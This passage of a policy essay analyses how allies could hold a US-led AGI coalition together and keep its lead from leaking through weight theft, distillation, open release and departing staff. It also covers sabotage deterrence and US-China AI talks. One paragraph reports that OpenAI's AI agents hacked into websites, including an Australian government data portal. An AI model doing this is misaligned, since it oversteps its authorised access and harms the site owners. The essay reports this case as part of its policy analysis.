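*Chipmaking machines* are the allies' best-known source of power and one of the slowest to take effect. A factory that already has its machines can go on making chips until the machines need parts or service. New machines would take many months to produce chips, which data centres would then have to install. Threatening to withhold machines is useful years before AGI, when the leader is planning its future supply. Halting deliveries of finished chips would work sooner but would need Taiwan's help.

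Even an immediate stop in chip supplies might matter little in a fast intelligence explosion. In Forethought's note on a joint project, MacAskill describes a scenario in which American leaders think AI methods could become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. If the leader's compute would otherwise have grown 3.3-fold a year, the recent world rate, six months without new chips would leave it with a little over half the compute it had planned. At the pace in MacAskill's scenario, better methods would make up the difference in about 19 days.

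That calculation assumes that research continues at full speed with fewer chips. If researchers need chips to test each new method, progress could slow roughly in proportion to the compute they lose, and access to chips would be a much stronger reason for members to stay. Experts disagree about this, and there has been no intelligence explosion to provide evidence either way.

*Compute on partners' soil* gives partners their fastest hold over the leader. A government can cut the power to a building in hours, without waiting for the leader's stocks to run down. If half the project's chips were abroad, as MacAskill proposes, the leader would lose half its compute at once. In his fast scenario, it would make up the loss in about 22 days, on the same generous assumption. If progress depended on compute, the leader's remaining work would take twice as long.

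A leader planning to leave would first move important work home, so partners should treat a shift in the best chips or newest models towards its territory as a warning. Shutdown switches could help if the leader had not disabled them, but the leader might doubt that the partners would close data centres they needed. The threat of a shutdown would be more believable if some sites outside the leader's territory could run useful models independently, so that the partners would still have those models afterwards.

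*Partners' staff* could leave within days if their governments ordered them to. Some would refuse, especially those with families and shares in the United States. The leader could also expel them first. When the 1946 law took effect, British scientists still in the United States lost access to papers they had written only days before. The June 2026 order likewise covered Anthropic's foreign employees, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes. As AI took over more of the research, recalling people would do less damage.

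*Partners' money* gives them leverage over the leader only until the project has spent it. The eight other founders would pay $150 billion towards a $1 trillion project. If they paid in advance, the leader would no longer need them. They could instead pay in instalments, each conditional on inspections and access to the newest model, but private investors might replace them as the project neared success.

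Treaties can make leaving politically harder, but they usually act slowly. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* describes one in which, if a violation goes unresolved, any member may give notice to end the whole agreement nine months later. In a fast intelligence explosion, the contest might be over by then. The threat also works only if every member is better off with the agreement, and a leader that wanted to go alone would welcome its end.

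Even long-standing agreements between close partners can weaken. The law professor Michael Geist (2026) wrote in July that the United States had confirmed it would not renew its trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, which could lead to years of negotiation. Years of notice before a member leaves may be tolerable in trade, but in an AI coalition they would help only if the members had to keep sharing new models during that time.

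American law may be the most underrated way to keep the United States sharing models with its allies. In 1946 it stopped officials from cooperating with Britain on nuclear weapons, and Congress did not change it substantially until 1958. The allies could try to benefit from the same inertia by persuading Congress to write their access into law, so that an administration had to keep sharing models unless Congress voted to stop. Companies and officials would then have a legal reason to refuse an order to cut partners off, and a court might suspend the order within days.

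Congress could still repeal the law, or a president could ignore it and argue about it afterwards. Secrecy would make the law easier to ignore, because nobody can sue over a model they don't know exists. But repeal would require a public vote, which would give partners some warning, and if an intelligence explosion took only months, a delay of several weeks would be valuable.

All these measures depend on noticing a breach. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements between two rival states or blocs. A side that breaks the agreement gains little if the other can respond at once. But it might secretly prepare ways around the restrictions on its chips, and it could then build up a lead if the other side needed time to remove the restrictions from its own. Allies would face the same problem inside a coalition, because the leader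 could remain a member in name while using its best model for its own research.

The strongest arrangement would therefore combine several of these forms of leverage. Partners would keep a large share of the compute at home, have inspectors in the leader's data centres, and get American legislation before they handed over their research or money. This might not stop a leader that was sure it could win alone, but it could keep the leader's chance of winning alone low for longer, which matters more in the example than any fixed penalty.

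### Why partners might leave

A smaller member might prefer to let others pay. Under MacAskill's plan, countries "in good standing" would share 10% of the equity without investing, half split equally and half by population. If about 190 countries qualified, one the size of the Netherlands would get roughly 0.04%. If it joined as an average founder instead, it would invest about $19 billion for a share of almost 1.9%. On profit alone, it would do better as a founder as long as the project was worth at least 2% more than it cost.

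Free-riding on protection would be more tempting because the members' promise not to use AI against countries in good standing would also cover non-members. A cabinet that expected the project to go ahead anyway might see little reason to spend $19 billion. The founders could reduce this temptation by reserving early access and a real vote for countries that paid, but that would give outsiders more reason to resent the project.

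Outside offers could break the coalition faster. In the example, the leader gains 28.4 by leaving after the shared research, while an average partner's share of the joint project is worth only 1.5 (0.01875 × 0.8 × 100). The leader could offer ten times that to the country whose machines it needed most and still be 13.4 better off than if it had stayed. The other partners would then lose their best means of pressure on the leader. China could also try to lure a supplier away, perhaps by offering a large market for the supplier's machines.

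Allies already have reasons to compete for favours. Geist wants Canada to seek a legal assurance that its companies will face the same security rules as American ones. If it can't get that, he suggests asking for access to frontier models before other allies. This makes sense for Canada, but if every ally did the same, Washington could play them off against each other. Partners that wanted to restrain the United States would need to promise one another not to make separate deals on chips or access, and to compensate any member that lost money by keeping the promise.

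A change of government could undo such promises. A new cabinet might object to the cost, distrust the United States, or oppose building AGI at all. One departure could also prompt others, because each member that left would raise the cost for the rest. d'Aspremont and colleagues consider only one firm moving at a time and note that large groups leaving together would need a different analysis. A coalition could therefore pass their test and still collapse if several members left at once.

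Elections would matter more in the years of preparation than during an intelligence explosion lasting a few months. A coalition that spent five years building data centres would face at least one American presidential election and several changes of government elsewhere. Its members should therefore publish the agreement, have their parliaments approve it, and explain it to opposition parties before building starts. Roosevelt and Churchill kept their agreement secret, and Congress passed the 1946 law before the responsible committee had heard of it.

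## Could the lead be kept from spreading beyond the bloc?

A coalition could keep all its members and still lose its lead if outsiders obtained what it had learned. Chip export limits slow outsiders down, but they don't stop knowledge or finished models from spreading. That can happen through stolen weights, training on a leading model's answers, open release, published research and departing staff.

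### How capability gets out

*Stolen weights* would help an outsider the most. Two well-known leaks came from people with authorised access. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to selected researchers in February 2023, and copies were circulating online about a week later. In January 2024, an employee at an early customer of the French developer Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models. Neither was a frontier model, but both leaks came through partners, and a coalition has more partners than a single company.

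Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, doesn't require breaking into the developer's systems. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and reported that such work has since spread from universities into ordinary industry.

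In September 2026 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, in breach of the developers' terms of use. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied from between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The broad accusation could still be right, but the error is a reason to trust the details less.

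An American official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers partly credited engineering, algorithms and data. Just Security points out that outsiders can hardly measure how much a developer gains from distillation. Distillation transfers selected skills, and a developer can't use it on a model it can't access. A bloc could therefore prevent distillation of its best model by keeping that model private, but it would lose customers and its allies would lose access.

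*Open release* means publishing a model's weights for anyone to download. The developer can't withdraw them, and users can remove the safeguards. China produces most of the leading open models, but American companies release some too, usually much less capable than their best. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, published two days before GPT-5, scored 9 points lower than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. A coalition would need a common rule on open release, since one member could otherwise publish what the rest wanted to withhold. It would have no control over Chinese releases, and Xi Jinping has urged other countries to take up open-source AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

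Published methods can spread within a year. Prime Intellect's 2024 training run across three continents used a version of a method that Google DeepMind had described the year before. Secrecy would slow this spread, but it would also cut the bloc's scientists off from outside criticism, and other researchers may find the same methods independently.

*Departing staff* can take knowledge with them that encryption doesn't protect. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets. He took thousands of confidential documents, which prosecutors said he used to support a start-up in China (Underhill, 2026, *Former Google Engineer Convicted in AI Trade Secret Theft Case*). The Justice Department dates his conduct to between May 2022 and April 2023, so the verdict came nearly three years after it ended, too late to protect the secrets.

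Most researchers who change jobs break no law, and treating them all as suspects could backfire. In 1955 the United States deported the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, whom it suspected of communist sympathies, and he went on to lead China's missile programme. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and a growing number now stay there to work.

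### How far behind are outsiders?

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. An earlier version of this comparison gave three months. The gap was 8 points on the capability index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Individual scores are much less certain than the average suggests. The Chinese open model Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 with an uncertainty range of almost 11 points, which is wider than the gap.

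Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It estimated that the best Chinese open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai matched the best models released four months earlier. The upper figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

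The gap in hacking ability may have widened since. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months. The Decoder reports that a joint British and American test found Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models. AISI had warned that its July result did not predict whether open models would soon repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

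These comparisons leave out models that developers keep for internal use, so the true lead could be longer. Models also tend to do better on published tests than on unfamiliar work, so the scores may overstate the ability of followers that train heavily for the tests. The scores also don't measure how many copies of a model an outsider could run. A follower with a weaker but cheaper model might partly compensate by running it more often. One attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

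80,000 Hours puts the lag for Chinese models in general at six and a half months across dozens of tests. In September President Trump claimed an American lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. His figure is well above the published measurements, though he may have had unreleased systems in mind.

### What is a four-month lead worth?

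The value of a lead depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability doubles every D months, a lead of L months makes the leader 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower.

| Capability doubles every | Four-month lead | Seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| Two months | 4 times | 11 times |
| One month | 16 times | 128 times |

"Capability" here has to mean something measurable, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish. A country whose models can finish tasks 16 times as long wouldn't be 16 times as powerful. Still, the same four-month lead could be a modest commercial advantage today and a very large military one during an intelligence explosion.

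The table assumes that followers speed up too and reach each level four months after the leader. If instead the leader's doubling time fell from four months to one while the follower's stayed at four, the leader would go from 2 times to about 45 times as capable as the follower in six months. The follower would then need another 22 months to reach the level the leader had at the end of those six months.

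Followers would speed up if they obtained the AI systems doing the leader's research. They could steal the weights, download an open model of similar ability, or buy access and use it to write their own research code. A successful theft would close the gap in a day, though a thief with a tenth of the chips could run only a tenth as many copies. Followers would also catch up if the leader ran into a problem it couldn't solve quickly, since they would keep improving until they met the same problem.

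A leak would therefore hurt a bloc most when its models are becoming able to automate AI research, which is also when it might want to pause. If the bloc had a six-month lead, a theft early in the pause could turn the planned delay into a race.

### The security cost of more members

Forethought lists weaker information security as a disadvantage of an international project, because more actors would take part. Suppose each site holding a readable copy of the weights has an independent 5% chance of a breach each year. With nine sites, the annual chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. Over five years it is 90%, compared with 23% for a single site. To bring the combined risk down to 5% a year, each of the nine sites would have to cut its own annual risk to less than 0.6%.

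The coalition could protect stored weights by encrypting them and splitting the key among nine members, six of whom must agree to unlock it. A thief would then have to breach at least six sites, and the chance of that happening in one year is about one in 870,000. But a site that runs the model has to decrypt the weights. If all nine run it, a thief needs to breach only one, and the risk is 37% again. The coalition could reduce this risk by running its newest model in one or two places and giving the other members remote access, but those members would then depend on the hosts.

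The assumption of independence is doubtful because the sites would probably use the same chips, software and contractors, so a single flaw might expose all of them. If the risk at each site is still 5% a year, the 37% figure is too high. In the extreme case where all nine sites are always breached together, the chance of losing the weights is only 5% a year. But the thief would then also get six shares of the split key in 5% of years, instead of one year in 870,000. Members should therefore keep their shares on different hardware, under different administrators.

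The sites are also unlikely to be equally secure. A thief will choose the weakest, so one careless member could add more risk than the other eight together. New members might have to withstand a trial attack by the others' security services before receiving readable weights.

### Racing and sabotage

Outsiders who expect a bloc to dominate them are likely to race, and the bloc may then cite their efforts as a reason not to slow down. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". If Chinese developers depend on American chips and models as much as 80,000 Hours argues, Sacks's warning exaggerates the danger of a pause, because they would have less to copy if American developers slowed down.

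A state that could not win the race might try to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that a state would see a rival's bid for AI dominance as a threat to its survival, whether the rival controlled its AI or lost control of it. The state would start by spying on the project. It could then corrupt the training, attack the power supply or cooling with malicious software, and finally bomb the data centres. If both sides knew this, neither would expect a bid for dominance to succeed. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the position of the leading AI powers.

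They want states to make their threats clear, build data centres away from cities and allow inspections, so that a dispute doesn't grow into a war. Wang, now head of AI at Meta, doubted in an essay published on 22 November 2026 that humanity could keep control of an AI a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. That fear gives even a government that doesn't want to dominate others a reason to consider sabotage.

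One objection is that a state might not know when to act. A nuclear test is easy to detect, but a better training method may leave no visible trace outside the laboratory. A government could attack an ordinary data centre by mistake or wait too long.

Sabotage may also achieve little. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. An AI developer that lost a data centre would normally still have its researchers and a copy of its weights stored elsewhere. A coalition with sites in nine countries would be harder to disable than one large campus.

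The most serious objection is that the threat of sabotage rewards haste. Under nuclear deterrence, each side can wait because it could still retaliate after being hit. A state relying on sabotage has to act before its rival finishes, and each month it waits makes success less likely. Bombing American data centres would also risk nuclear war, so American leaders might not believe the threat. A supporter could reply that covert sabotage carries less risk and only has to make a bid for dominance less attractive. That is reasonable if the sabotage causes only small delays, but a country that expected to win within months might accept such delays.

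The coalition's smaller host countries may be the most exposed to attack. A rival might think it safer to hit a data centre in a partner country than one in Virginia. Iran, for example, threatened Stargate UAE. Before accepting data centres, a host should know whether the other members would treat an attack on those sites as an attack on themselves.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of a round of trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another exchange in November. An investor quoted in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, asked whether the text would define an "incident"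 and who would staff the channel on each side. A stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion and a market crash might all qualify as incidents.

Such a channel could prevent one of the worst mistakes in the sabotage scenario. OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If agents did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing would have to judge quickly whether Washington had ordered an attack. A call from the American government might help, but only if Beijing could verify what it was told.

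Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). The main result he reported afterward was a narrower understanding that neither side would launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. Without a text, the two sides have no agreed definition of human involvement to refer to, and it could mean anything from planning an operation to approving a machine's recommendation in seconds.

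Trump's position is unclear. He said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. In the same week, he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. These statements could be consistent if he meant rules that the United States and China set for themselves.

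So far the dialogue concerns accidents and military command, and neither government has agreed to limit its frontier development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He adds that Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident in the American lead. That confidence also makes Trump less willing to share it, and in September he told reporters, "I'm not looking to open it up." The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in December.

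### Would a share of the benefits help?

Outsiders would have less reason to race or steal if they expected to do well without their own frontier AI. MacAskill's plan for a joint project offers cooperative non-members equity and other benefits, which they would lose if they trained frontier models.

Whether this would deter theft depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose that stealing the weights is worth 100 to a country and an attempt has a 20% chance of success, so its expected value is 20. If the bloc would detect half of all attempts and then withdraw the country's benefits, those benefits must be worth more than 40 for the expected loss to exceed the expected gain. If it would detect only one attempt in ten, they must be worth more than 200, twice as much as the stolen model. The bloc may therefore spend less by improving detection than by offering larger benefits.

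The offer would suit countries with no realistic prospect of building frontier AI. A country such as Kenya would give up very little and gain income and access. It could also help the bloc by refusing to let smugglers or hackers work from its territory. But China offers such countries an alternative. At a summit in New Delhi in 2026, Xi proposed a shared open-source community and cloud platform for the BRICS countries. Some countries may therefore accept both offers.

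China itself would have much more to give up. With about a sixth of the world's people, it would get roughly 1% of the equity under MacAskill's plan, compared with 52% for the United States. A government whose developers are about six months behind seems very unlikely to accept that in exchange for ending frontier training. Even a larger payment might not be enough, because China could reasonably fear that the bloc would stop paying once it had won. China would probably want inspectors in the bloc's data centres and a way to verify limits on military use, which would also expose the bloc's secrets.

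The form of the benefits affects security too. Outsiders who can query a model can try to distil it by training their own model on its answers, so offering them cheap access could help the lead spread beyond the bloc. Profits, medicines and finished engineering designs reveal much less about how the model works. Access to older models would also be fairly safe, since open models of similar ability would already exist.
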